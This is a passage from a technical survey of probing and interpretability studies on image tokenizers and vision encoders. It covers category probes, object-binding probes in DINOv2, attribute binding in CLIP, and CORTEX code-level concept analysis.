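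TokLIP's design offers better evidence, and it suggests a different conclusion. Lin and colleagues froze an existing VQGAN tokenizer and trained a vision transformer to turn its codes into CLIP-like features. They report that, without training on the class labels, the resulting model classifies ImageNet pictures more accurately than VILA-U or QLIP. The transformer received only the codes, so the information about object categories must have survived both reconstruction training and rounding. Recovering it took a large network that started from SigLIP2's weights and was trained on 80 to 125 million image-text pairs. A language model that reads the same codes directly has to learn to recover this information itself.

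## Probes on frozen encoders: categories, attributes and object grouping

TokLIP needed a large network to recover object categories from VQGAN's codes. A linear probe, by contrast, only computes weighted sums, so it succeeds only if the encoder has already separated the categories. Probing a frozen encoder with no language model attached therefore tests how the encoder itself arranges the information in an image.

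### Categories

*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear classifier on the output of each of several frozen networks, using ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. *DINO-Tok* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on the same dataset, mostly with smaller encoders. The table gives the percentage of validation photographs that each classifier labelled correctly.

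| Network | What it learned from | Zhang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Different views of the same image | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| SigLIP2 (left), SigLIP (right) | Captions | 85.6 | 79.1 |
| CLIP | Captions | 83.3 | – |
| MAE | Rebuilding hidden patches | – | 68.0 |
| VGG network of a perceptual loss | Class labels | 66.1 | – |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | Rebuilding the whole image | 5.6 | about 8 |

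The last row is for the network that compresses pictures for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Like BAGEL's autoencoder, it produces continuous vectors without a codebook, so quantisation can't explain its low score. Its decoder can rebuild a recognisable picture of a dog from these vectors, but a linear probe on the same vectors rarely classifies the dog correctly.

Part of the gap arises because Zhang and colleagues gave the probe one summary vector from DINOv2 or CLIP, but the whole flattened grid from the autoencoder. The probe has separate weights for each position in the grid, so it has to learn to recognize a dog on the left of the picture separately from a dog on the right. The summary vector from a semantic encoder already combines information from across the picture.

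An earlier worry was that class labels might leak into a tokenizer through its perceptual loss. The VGG network in the perceptual-loss row learned from ImageNet's labels, so its score of 66.1% is expected. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was trained with a perceptual loss, scored only 5.6%, so any label information that leaked into it was not in a form that a linear probe could read.

MAE, the masked autoencoder, also learns by reconstruction. During training it receives only a minority of an image's patches and has to rebuild the pixels of the rest. It uses no captions or labels, yet a linear probe on its features reached 68.0%, 16 points below a DINOv2 encoder of the same size. An ordinary autoencoder receives the whole image and can do well by copying it, but MAE has to infer what is missing, and recognizing that a visible ear belongs to a dog helps. Training by reconstruction can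 therefore produce features from which a linear probe can read categories.

Jia and colleagues also measured the effect of quantisation. Their tokenizer combines the last layer of a frozen DINOv3 encoder, DINOv2's successor, with an early layer that keeps more texture. The continuous form scored 85.0%. The quantised form, which gives each position one code for meaning and one for texture, each from a codebook of 16,384 entries, scored 77.2%. Quantising to 28 bits per position therefore lowered the score by about 8 points, while the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, which is not quantised, scored more than 70 points below the semantic encoders.

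To keep that loss small, the team quantised only the 32 directions in which DINOv3's features vary most and added a training term that pulls the result towards the original features. When they quantised all 768 dimensions, the tokenizer used only 2.3% of its codebook.

None of these figures is for VQGAN itself. Mao, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Images are Worth Variable Length of Representations*, probed it on seven other datasets, together with TiTok, a tokenizer that compresses an image into a short sequence of codes instead of a grid. They also tested their own encoder, DOVE, which adds a small transformer to VQGAN and produces a variable number of continuous vectors. Four of the datasets give the picture:

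| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| TiTok, 32 tokens | 24.9 | 6.1 | 23.2 | 4.4 |
| TiTok, 128 tokens | 18.3 | 3.1 | 20.3 | 3.0 |
| VQGAN | 41.2 | 19.4 | 40.5 | 15.2 |
| DOVE | 54.3 | 31.1 | 48.4 | 30.6 |

VQGAN scores well above chance, so a linear probe can read some category information from it. But 41% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, can't be compared with 86% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. CIFAR's images are also only 32 pixels wide, while the tokenizers were trained on 256-pixel images. Mao and colleagues did not test a semantic encoder for comparison. They also probed each network's hidden layers instead of its output tokens, so their results don't measure the codes that a language model would receive.

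### How much depends on the probe

An encoder could reduce each image to two numbers, each +1 or −1, that are equal exactly when the image shows a dog. A probe that multiplies the two numbers can always tell whether there is a dog. A linear probe does no better than chance on a balanced set, because no weighted sum can separate (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Linear probes therefore favour encoders that already lay out categories along separate directions, and training on captions or labels rewards that layout.

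De Goede, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization*, show how much the choice of probe can matter. They trained three tokenizers with the same reconstruction losses on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each tokenizer decides how many tokens an image needs to reach a requested quality. The baseline, KARL, measures quality by pixel error. GIST-1 measures it by the distance between the DINOv3 features of the rebuilt and original images, and GIST uses both measures. DINOv3 is used only to measure quality, and no loss trains the tokens to match its features.

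The team then used the same frozen vectors to classify images in two ways. The simpler method averaged each image's vectors and took a vote among the labels of the 20 training images with the most similar averages. The other trained an attentive probe, which learns which tokens to attend to and how to combine them before it classifies the image. Based on the dimensions given, this probe has more than ten million weights, whereas a linear probe on the averaged vectors would have about 100,000.

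| Tokenizer | Nearest neighbours (average over token counts) | Attentive probe, 64 tokens | Attentive probe, 192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARL | 23.4 | 55.2 | 61.4 |
| GIST | 28.6 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| GIST-1 | 37.3 | 61.2 | 65.4 |

Switching probes raised KARL's accuracy by more than 30 points, far more than any difference between the tokenizers. GIST-1's lead over KARL shrank from 12 points to 6 at 64 tokens and from 15 to 4 at 192. Much of GIST-1's advantage with the simpler probe therefore came from how easily its categories could be read.

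De Goede and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that semantic control increases the category information in the tokens. That may be true, but a stronger probe might narrow the gap further. Their probes also read the encoder's output before it is reduced to 12 numbers per token and quantised, so the codes may hold less category information than the probes found.

Encoders can rank differently when they are tested with a language model, which is much more powerful than any of these probes. Mao and colleagues connected their encoders to Vicuna-7B and trained it to answer questions about images. On VQAv2, the 128-token TiTok scored 43.3 and VQGAN 40.2, although VQGAN had more than twice TiTok's accuracy in the CIFAR-10 probe. Both VQAv2 scores are poor, and the language model received output tokens while the probes used hidden layers. Even so, the reversal suggests that a linear probe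 alone is not a reliable way to predict a multimodal model's performance.

### Which patches belong to the same object

A model may detect a dog and a ball without representing which patches belong to which. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can be determined from the vectors of two patches in an image if the patches lie on the same object. They call this yes-or-no question IsSameObject, and took the correct answers from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects.

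Their main probe has the form

p(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b), with W₂ = SW₁

where x and y are the two patch vectors and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. W₁ is a learned matrix that shortens each vector to a few coordinates, and b is a learned offset. S is a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s. It makes agreement on some coordinates count for "same" and on others count against it, and it ensures that swapping the two patches doesn't change the answer. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies coordinates of one patch by coordinates of the other.

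Suppose W₁ shortens the vectors to two coordinates, S has only +1s, and b is −1. The vector for the dog's ear becomes (2, 0.5), the one for its tail (1.8, 0.3), and the one for the ball (−1, 1). The ear and tail score 3.6 + 0.15 − 1 = 2.75, which gives a probability of 0.94. The ear and ball score −2 + 0.5 − 1 = −2.5, which gives a probability of 0.08.

The quadratic probe clearly outperformed a linear one, which adds a score for each patch. Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents IsSameObject in quadratic form, matching the way attention compares patches. But part of the gap comes from the question itself. Adding a score for each of two things can't in general determine whether they are the same, as the example with two equal numbers showed, so a linear probe would struggle with almost any encoder. A probe that first assigns each patch to a class and then checks whether the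 classes agree is a better comparison. It also did worse than the quadratic probe, so DINOv2's vectors contain more information about grouping than the class of each patch.

Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. This is the baseline for the scores below, and the third column gives the share of its errors that the probe eliminated.

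| Encoder | Best accuracy (%) | Baseline errors eliminated | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 51% | 1.00 |
| Large transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP (large) | 82.9 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE (large) | 76.3 | 14% | 0.13 |

Even the small DINOv2 beats the large CLIP, so model size does not explain the ranking. But CLIP may have been at a disadvantage because it processed only part of each scene at a time. It takes 224-pixel images, so the team cut each 518-pixel scene into crops to align CLIP's patches with DINOv2's.

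MAE did worst, and its best layer was near the input, where patches still resemble their pixels. A much simpler rule, a single cut-off on the distance between two patch embeddings, reached 77.2%, slightly above MAE's best. MAE's result fits the view that reconstructing pixels gives a model only a weak incentive to group patches into objects. But it is only indirect evidence about VQGAN or the tokenizers in Chameleon and Emu3, because MAE has no codebook, does not have to compress an image into a few thousand bits, and trains on images with most patches missing. Li and colleagues did not test a vector-quantised tokenizer.

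Grouping in DINOv2 also changes with depth. The team made a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe linked patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it separated the individual cars, and towards the end it increasingly grouped all the cars as one object. A linear probe for each patch's position also became much less accurate around layer 21 of 24. The two changes may be connected, because only location distinguishes the identical cars.

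Li and colleagues also argue that the grouping signal occupies only a few dimensions. They subtracted the vectors of one car from those of three identical copies, patch by patch, and the differences formed three separate clusters along three directions. But the four cars were in different places, so the clusters could reflect location as much as object identity.

#### Is the grouping signal used?

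To test whether DINOv2 depends on this information, the team intervened at layer 18. They used the trained probe to isolate the part of each patch vector that carries the grouping signal, then shuffled only these parts among the patches of an image. They retrained simple classifiers to mark out regions by class or by individual object, and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. They also recomputed DINO's training loss.

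| Patches shuffled | Overlap by class (%) | Overlap by individual object (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

Shuffling hurt the separation of individual objects most, as expected if the isolated part carries grouping. The DINO loss rose by about 9%, which is the best evidence that the network itself uses the signal, because this measure involves no retrained classifier. The experiment has no control that shuffled an equally large but unrelated part of the vectors, so some of the damage might come from disturbing the network in general rather than from losing the grouping signal.

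In a second intervention, Li and colleagues used the true outlines to replace each patch's grouping part with the average for its object. Overlap by individual object rose to 37.0%, a small gain given that the intervention supplied information from the correct answer. They say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. They also did not attach a language model, so it remains open whether a multimodal model would rely on the signal when answering questions.

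#### The spatial limit

Most same-object pairs in such a test lie near each other, which means that a probe could do well merely by joining up neighbouring patches. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore checked how the answer depends on distance. Looking only at pairs that do lie on the same object, Singal found that the probability of "same" falls roughly as

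P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how fast the link weakens, and c is a floor that remains at any distance. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with outlined objects, the probability in DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, so the part that depends on distance halves about every 4 and 5 patches respectively.

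The decline appeared with three types of probe and among objects of similar size. Its steepness depended heavily on the probe, with drops from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3, so the exact range is uncertain. In the ADE20K scenes, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects covering 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those covering 64 or more. If the dog fills most of the photograph, its ear and tail may therefore be only weakly linked, while the parts of the small ball are strongly linked.

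A gradual decline is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The floor alone is also weak evidence, because the probe gives some probability to pairs from different objects too. Singal's comparison of same-class and different-class objects is more informative. At each DINO model's best layer, the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two different objects of the same class, such as two dogs, than objects of different classes, such as a dog and a ball. The gap was about 5 or 6 points for a rule based only on the similarity of the two vectors. The learned signal therefore mixes object identity with class, which agrees with the red-car test.

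Singal also confirmed the contrast between CLIP and MAE by measuring the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair. CLIP reached 0.85 and MAE 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Each figure comes from one layer and one probe, so the results don't rule out a stronger signal elsewhere in MAE. Singal did not identify why the link weakens with distance.

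### Which colour goes with which shape

A related problem arises with CLIP, which summarizes an image in a single vector. If this vector were the sum of a vector for each attribute in the scene, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere would give red + cube + blue + sphere, the same sum as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. A probe could find "red" and "cube" in both, but the vector would not record which color belonged to which shape.

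When CLIP matches images to captions, it recognises the colours and shapes but often confuses which colour goes with which shape. Yet probes trained on the image vectors alone, or on the text vectors alone, can recover the right pairs. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) looked for an explanation in the structure of the vectors.

They found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is approximately the sum of one vector per object. To estimate the vector for "red cube", they averaged CLIP's vectors over all scenes containing a red cube. In one set of rendered scenes, object vectors explained 84% of the variation among image vectors, while separate vectors for the individual attributes explained 71%. Both estimates took the objects' positions into account. Adding up attribute vectors therefore explains most of the variation, but the object vectors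 also carry information that identifies the combination of attributes.

#### Replacing an object

If scenes are sums of objects, one can edit a scene by arithmetic. The team took the vector z of a scene, subtracted the vector of one object and added that of another with a single attribute changed:

z′ = z − u(red cube) + u(blue cube)

They then tested whether a probe could read the new objects from z′ and whether a search matched z′ to the intended scene. In CLEVR, a dataset of rendered geometric solids, the edited CLIP vectors passed the probe test 98% of the time and the search test almost always. With object vectors estimated from pictures of a single object, the success rates were 86% and 97%. DINO's vectors did nearly as well in the probe test but less well in the search test, especially on the more varied rendered scenes, where they scored 76% compared with 94% for CLIP's.

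These tests edited an encoder's summary vector and checked the result by reading the vector again. They show that the representation can be manipulated, but not that a multimodal model's output would change as intended, because no language model described the edited scene and no decoder drew it. LLaVA receives patch vectors instead of this summary vector, and their positions offer another way to link "red" to "ball".

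Uselis and colleagues also removed parts of the image vectors and trained new probes on what was left:

| Removed from the vector | CLIP: attributes | CLIP: objects | Untrained network: attributes | Untrained network: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Attribute vectors | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Object vectors | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Subtracting mismatched object or attribute vectors did little damage, so the damage depends on which components are removed. In the row for attribute vectors, one probe could hardly identify the colours and shapes after the removal, but another could still identify 85% of the objects. Identifying an object as a red cube includes identifying its colour, so the colour was still encoded in a form that the linear attribute probe could not read.

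The last two columns come from a network with random weights. A probe still identified 71% of the objects from its output, because different objects in simple rendered scenes produce different pixels, and even a random network preserves many of those differences. CLIP's 96% should therefore be compared with a baseline of 71%. None of the category probes above included an untrained network, so some of their accuracy may also come from differences that a random network would preserve.

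#### Why images and captions disagree

The object vectors explain why probes work within images or within text. To explain why matching images to text fails, Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP builds these vectors by a general rule. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations left out of the training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right attributes, but for CLIP's image encoder they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. The vectors for "red sphere" and "blue cube" apparently give little help in predicting the one for "red cube". If the image and text encoders each develop their own vector for every combination, there is no reason for their vectors to match on unfamiliar ones. The team considers this a likely cause of the mismatch but has not proved it.

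The problem isn't inherent in using a single vector. The researchers trained small CLIP-like models from scratch on artificial scenes described by symbols, and tested them only on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them to identify new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was generally enough, though with 125,000, the largest setting, they needed somewhere between 30% and 40%.

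The models that succeeded combined attributes by something close to multiplication. If red and cube are each +1 and blue and sphere are each −1, a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere has the same attribute totals as one with a blue cube and a red sphere, zero for colour and zero for shape. Multiplying colour by shape within each object and adding the products gives 2 for the first scene and −2 for the second.

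When Uselis and colleagues fitted a formula with such products to CLIP and DINOv2, it again recovered attributes but almost no unfamiliar objects. To turn a red ball blue in CLIP's summary vector, the method that worked needs a vector for "blue ball", estimated from pictures that contain one. Subtracting a general "red" and adding a general "blue" is not enough, because that doesn't specify whether the ball or something else in the picture should change colour.

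## What the codes of a reconstruction tokenizer stand for

Editing CLIP's summary vector took a separate vector for each combination of attributes. Editing a reconstruction tokenizer's codes seems simpler, since they can be part of a model's vocabulary alongside words. A researcher could find a dog in an image by looking for the code for "dog" and turn it into a cat by replacing that code with the one for "cat", but only if each code has a meaning of its own, as words do.

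### Do codes behave like words?

*Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) compares the codes of five tokenizers with ordinary text. The five are Chameleon's tokenizer, three from CompVis (the research group behind VQGAN) and one from the image generator LlamaGen. All were trained to reconstruct images, and their codebooks have between 1,024 and 16,384 entries.

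In most languages, word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The 100th most common word, for example, appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. The paper's results show that single visual codes do not follow this law, although its abstract states that visual codes do. Most codes occur about equally often, and nearly all codes appear within the first 100 images. Sequences of three or more codes fit the law better.

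The tokenizer uses its codes fairly evenly, which makes them hard to compress. Huffman coding, which gives frequent symbols shorter bit strings, shrank text by 35% but visual codes by only 3%. I would expect this from a tokenizer trained to pack a picture into few bits, since a rarely used code wastes capacity. But frequencies don't show what a code means. Two codebooks could have identical frequency curves even if one sorted patches by animal and the other by shade of brown.

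To study what the codes mean, Chan and colleagues used SPIN, a dataset with labels for whole objects, their parts and their sub-parts, such as a dog, its head and its ear. Purity is the accuracy of guessing the label from a code by always choosing the label that most often accompanies it. The last three columns show how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the label. All figures are percentages.

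| Tokenizer | Purity: wholes | Purity: parts | Purity: sub-parts | Uncertainty removed: wholes | Uncertainty removed: parts | Uncertainty removed: sub-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| CompVis, 64-pixel images | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| CompVis, 256-pixel images | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| CompVis, VQGAN for ImageNet | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
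| LlamaGen | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 13.3 |

Purity is highest for parts in all five rows of the table, and Chan and colleagues conclude that codes mostly represent parts of objects. The other measure contradicts this conclusion, with parts ranking last in every row and wholes ranking first in four, although the paper's text says sub-parts rank first.

Purity also depends on how common the labels are. If 4% of all part labels were "leg", guessing "leg" for every code would give 4% purity. Three tokenizers have almost the same purity at each level and remove less than 2% of the uncertainty, so their purity probably reflects common labels more than anything the codes represent. The labels also apply to whole images, so a code for grass can count towards "dog". The figures are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion about parts. They are better evidence that a typical code has little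 to do with any object label, though the averages could hide a few codes with a clear meaning.

Codes respond to appearance. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) distorted 1,000 images at ten increasing levels and compared their codes' histogram with that of the originals. For every type of distortion, the distance between the histograms grew steadily as the level increased, so a blurred dog and a sharp one get noticeably different codes.

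Quantisation may not be the main reason that codes match objects so poorly. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to tokenizers' vectors before and after quantisation, and the average scores were nearly identical for all but two methods, neither of which uses a learned codebook. The images were medical, but the result suggests that if a linear classifier can't find a category in the codes, it may not have been able to find it before quantisation either.

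### Codes trained on semantic features

VQ-KD keeps the codebook but trains its codes to reconstruct the features of a pretrained encoder, called the teacher, instead of the pixels. A separate decoder then learns to turn the codes into images. *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares VQ-KD with VQGAN and argues that several categories share each VQGAN code, while each VQ-KD code has a clear meaning.

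Their evidence is a plot of the vectors for images from four ImageNet classes (golden retriever, pirate ship, valley and sea anemone), made with t-SNE, a method that flattens high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional map. VQ-KD's vectors form a group for each class, whereas VQGAN's are mixed together. But the teacher for this version of VQ-KD had learned to classify ImageNet pictures, so this grouping is to be expected.

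Counting how often each code occurs in each class would be a much better test. *On the Role of Discrete Tokenization in Visual Representation Learning* (2024) proposes a measure based on a matrix of such counts, with a row for each code and a column for each true class. In theory, the paper's ideal tokenizer for training on masked images would give every image its class label as a code, provided that different views of an image always belong to the same class.

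Wang and colleagues measured how well a generator could predict the codes. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the generator chooses between at each step. It was 117 for VQGAN and 54 for VQ-KD with CLIP as the teacher. VQ-KD scored lower even though it used its whole codebook, while VQGAN used only 4.9% of its own, which makes prediction easier. Because the generator receives the class label, one would expect lower perplexity if codes followed categories. With MAE as the teacher, however, perplexity rose to 280. Rebuilding features instead of pixels is evidently not enough to make codes predictable; the teacher also matters, and MAE itself learned by rebuilding pixels.

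Xie, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE-VL*, add SigLIP's features to the encoder's output before quantising it, then train the codes to rebuild both the picture and those features. They conclude that a code can represent a semantic concept, and illustrate this with two images. In one, separate codes mark a cat's ears and the area near its nose, but no code marks the whole cat. In the other, a code marks strawberries. Two images can't show whether the same codes appear on other cats, or on things that aren't cats. Adding the semantic features also improves scores on understanding benchmarks, but that result concerns the whole set of codes.

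*SemHiTok* (2025), which quantises the features of a frozen CLIP or SigLIP encoder, also illustrates its codes with sample patches. According to the caption, the patches of one code share "similar pixel-level features", although the codebook was trained on semantic features. People can easily read either pixel-level or semantic similarity into a handful of patches.

### CORTEX: finding the codes for a concept

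*Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) introduced CORTEX, which searches for the codes associated with a concept and tests them. The team used a VQGAN model to generate 1,000 training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A transformer in this model picks a 16-by-16 grid of codes, and the decoder turns the grid into a picture. The team then trained a classifier to predict the class from the grid of codebook vectors. The best version was right 53% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so the grid as a whole carries a lot of category information.

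The sample-level method scores the codes in one image. It measures how much the classifier's probability for a class would change if each number in the grid changed slightly, and averages this gradient over several noisy copies of the grid:

S = average of ∇p(class | E + noise), and score at position i = maxₖ |Sₖ,ᵢ|

where E is the grid of vectors and k runs over the numbers in each vector. If the vector at a dog's eye had only three numbers, with average gradients of 0.02, −0.30 and 0.10, the code there would score 0.30. The formula drops the sign. A high score therefore means that the classifier is sensitive to the code, not necessarily that the code counts in favour of the class.

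To describe a whole class, CORTEX takes the 20 highest-scoring codes in each image and keeps the 100 that recur most often. In the published examples, high-scoring codes mark the red crown of a black grouse and the flame of a candle.

#### Masking and replacing codes

Yang and colleagues covered the regions belonging to these 100 codes in new images and ran four pretrained image classifiers on the result. On average, the masks hid about 42 of the 256 regions. The accuracy of one of them, ResNet50, fell by 46.6 points from 56.1%. As a baseline, the team masked the 100 most frequent codes in the class, which hid about 64 regions but lowered accuracy by only 41.9 points, so CORTEX picks out more informative regions.

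The size of the effect depends a lot on the classifier, though. ViT-B/16 started at 59.0% and lost only 9.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the baseline, so it could evidently still recognise most of the objects it had recognised before. Part of the large drop in ResNet50 may be caused by the masks themselves.

The codebook-level method searches for codes that would express a concept, whether or not they occur in the image. For every position in a chosen region, it keeps a probability for each of the 16,384 codes and adjusts these probabilities to increase the classifier's confidence in the target class. Choosing a single code is not differentiable, so CORTEX uses the Gumbel-softmax. This adds random noise to the log-probabilities, picks the code with the highest total, and passes the gradient through a smoothed version of the choice.

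The team tested this on 500 generated images of ten kinds of bird, arranged in pairs. They tried to turn each bird into its partner by replacing the codes in a fixed 4-by-4 block, 16 of the 256. The average probability that the four outside classifiers assigned to the target species rose from at most 0.016 to between 0.12 and 0.18. The probability of the original species fell from almost 0.8 to about 0.5, still well above the target's. Searching among codes worked better than optimising continuous vectors and then rounding them. But the edit was far from complete, perhaps partly because a fixed block will often miss the features that distinguish two birds.

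#### The model's representation or the classifier's?

CORTEX's scores come from the gradients of a classifier that Yang and colleagues trained. The calculation uses neither the transformer that picks the codes nor the decoder that turns them into an image. If VQGAN usually generated goldfinches on thistles, codes for thistles could score highly because they help the classifier recognize goldfinches, even if VQGAN could generate a goldfinch without them.

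Masking covers parts of a finished picture, so it tests only which regions image classifiers need. Replacing codes directly changes the decoder's input. Classifiers that played no part in the search also responded, so the new codes must have produced some visible features of the target bird. This is evidence of limited editability, but it doesn't show that the transformer relies on these codes when it generates a bird. One could test that by changing a few codes partway through generation and checking whether later codes change to match.

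The same question arises with CORTEX's best-known example. Yang and colleagues used DALL-E mini, a small text-to-image model, to generate 10,000 images each of "a black doctor in the hospital" and "a white doctor in the hospital". They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, selected ten codes for each group, and counted these codes in 2,000 images of "a doctor in the hospital". The codes associated with white doctors appeared 8.55 times per image, compared with 2.32 times for those associated with black doctors.

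The "white" codes could outnumber the "black" ones even in a set of images with equal numbers of white and black doctors, so a ratio of 3.7 doesn't imply almost four white doctors for every black one. Suppose the "white" codes appeared 15 times in an image of a white doctor and twice in one of a black doctor, while the "black" codes appeared 4 times in an image of a black doctor and once in one of a white doctor. A balanced set would then average 8.5 "white" codes and 2.5 "black" ones per image, a ratio of 3.4. The ratio also depends on the settings, falling from 3.7 to 2.0 when the team selected codes from the top 5 in each image instead of the top 20. The bias is probably real, since Yang and colleagues report that the neutral prompt consistently produced white male doctors, but counting the doctors in the pictures would measure it more directly than counting codes.

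### Meaning in arrangements of codes

A classifier can recognise a bird from the grid even though single codes have little connection with objects. This is probably because much of the meaning lies in how the codes are arranged. For example, if one code stands for a dark patch and another for a light patch, a dark patch surrounded by eight light ones could be an eye, but the same nine codes could also be rearranged to form a light wall with a dark corner.

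In a 16-by-16 grid over a 256-pixel image, each code corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, although the decoder also lets it affect the area around that square. Replacing one code on a dog's back might change the texture of the coat there. Turning the dog into a cat requires changing the codes for the muzzle, ears, paws and outline together, and the new codes have to fit each other and the background.

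CORTEX's incomplete bird edits fit this account, as does the design of *LG-VQ* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a method for aligning a codebook with captions. LG-VQ matches words to the output of a transformer that has processed all the codes in the image, rather than to isolated codes. Given that output and the rest of the caption, a decoder filled in a missing word correctly 84% of the time for photographs of birds. But the other words in the caption make the missing one much easier to guess, so this figure doesn't measure how much the codes contribute.

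Chan and colleagues looked for structure among codes by fitting grammars to them. Perplexity was about 25 for captions and about 600 to 740 for images, which suggests that codes don't combine the way words do. But the researchers read the grid of codes row by row, which puts vertical neighbors far apart in the sequence, so the grammar could easily miss a part such as an eye that spans several rows. None of these studies tried the more direct tests of shuffling an image's codes before classifying it or replacing more and more of them until the object changes.

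### When a code isn't tied to a place

In one-dimensional tokenizers such as TiTok, each token comes from a learned query, a vector that can gather information from anywhere in the image, so a single code can affect the whole image. Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, used a tokenizer with only 32 tokens per image and transferred both appearance and semantic attributes by copying codes from one image to another. Particular positions in the sequence control properties such as blur, lighting and sharpness, so a code's meaning depends on its position.

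Lao Beyer and colleagues also edited images by adjusting the tokens until CLIP scored the decoded image as a better match for a given text. As with CORTEX, an outside model guides the search, so a successful edit shows that suitable codes exist, but not that the tokenizer has a separate code for the concept. *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) warns that one-dimensional tokenizers can learn highly entangled tokens, whose effects depend on one another. Its own tokenizer is trained on images decoded from swapped tokens to strengthen each token's effect.

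In October 2026, Guo, Tang and colleagues, in *MoETok*, reported a division of labour among such tokens. They measured whether each query attends to the same region in every image or follows the content. For a query with average attention pattern m and variance v across images, the measure is

V = v / (v + ‖m − u‖²)

where u is attention spread evenly over the image. They call queries with V above 0.5 Content queries and the rest Detail queries. In tokenizers trained without semantic features, V was low throughout. Only tokenizers with semantic training developed a small group of Content queries.

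Guo and colleagues then compared the two groups in a standard tokenizer and in MoETok, their own design, which sends different tokens through different subnetworks. Both tokenizers learned to reconstruct images and SigLIP2's features. The input to the linear probe is the average of the encoder's vectors before quantisation.

| Tokenizer | Tokens kept | Category probe (%) | rFID of rebuilt images |
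|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All 256 | 69.80 | 1.52 |
| Standard | 2 Content | 66.97 | Failed (above 300) |
| Standard | 254 Detail | 67.66 | 1.56 |
| MoETok | All 256 | 74.05 | 1.37 |
| MoETok | 20 Content | 76.01 | Failed (above 300) |
| MoETok | 236 Detail | 70.35 | 2.08 |

Two Content tokens are almost enough to identify the category, but the Detail tokens identify it about as well, so the category isn't stored only in the Content tokens. The reconstruction column shows that the standard tokenizer rebuilds images almost as well without its two Content tokens, so its decoder barely uses them. If the image shows a dog, for example, "dog" can be decoded from those tokens, but replacing them with a cat's would probably still produce a picture of a dog. MoETok's decoder depends more on its 20 Content tokens. Reconstruction from Content tokens alone fails, but this is weaker evidence, because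 a decoder trained on 256 tokens may fail with so few regardless of what they contain.

Guo and colleagues also blanked out one token at a time and compared the pictures. Removing a Detail token mostly changed the region that its query attends to. These tokens can therefore be located by the region they affect, but that region may contain part of a dog, part of a ball or both.

Sparse autoencoders might find combinations of codes that correspond to objects, but a literature search found no study that applies one to a reconstruction tokenizer. *CASL* (2026) trains one inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. *LASERS* (2024) uses sparse combinations of dictionary entries instead of vector quantisation, but to generate images rather than to explain a model. Training a sparse autoencoder on single codebook vectors would reveal little, because there are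 few of them and each is the same in every picture. The decoder's inner layers would be a more promising place to look for objects such as dogs, because neighbouring codes have already mixed there.

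## Finding and changing concepts inside semantic encoders

Researchers have trained many sparse autoencoders on CLIP, though perhaps none on reconstruction tokenizers. They aim to find a direction for a concept, change its strength, and see how this affects CLIP's classifications, LLaVA's answers, or a picture decoded from the edited vector. They make these edits inside the encoder, before its output reaches a projector.

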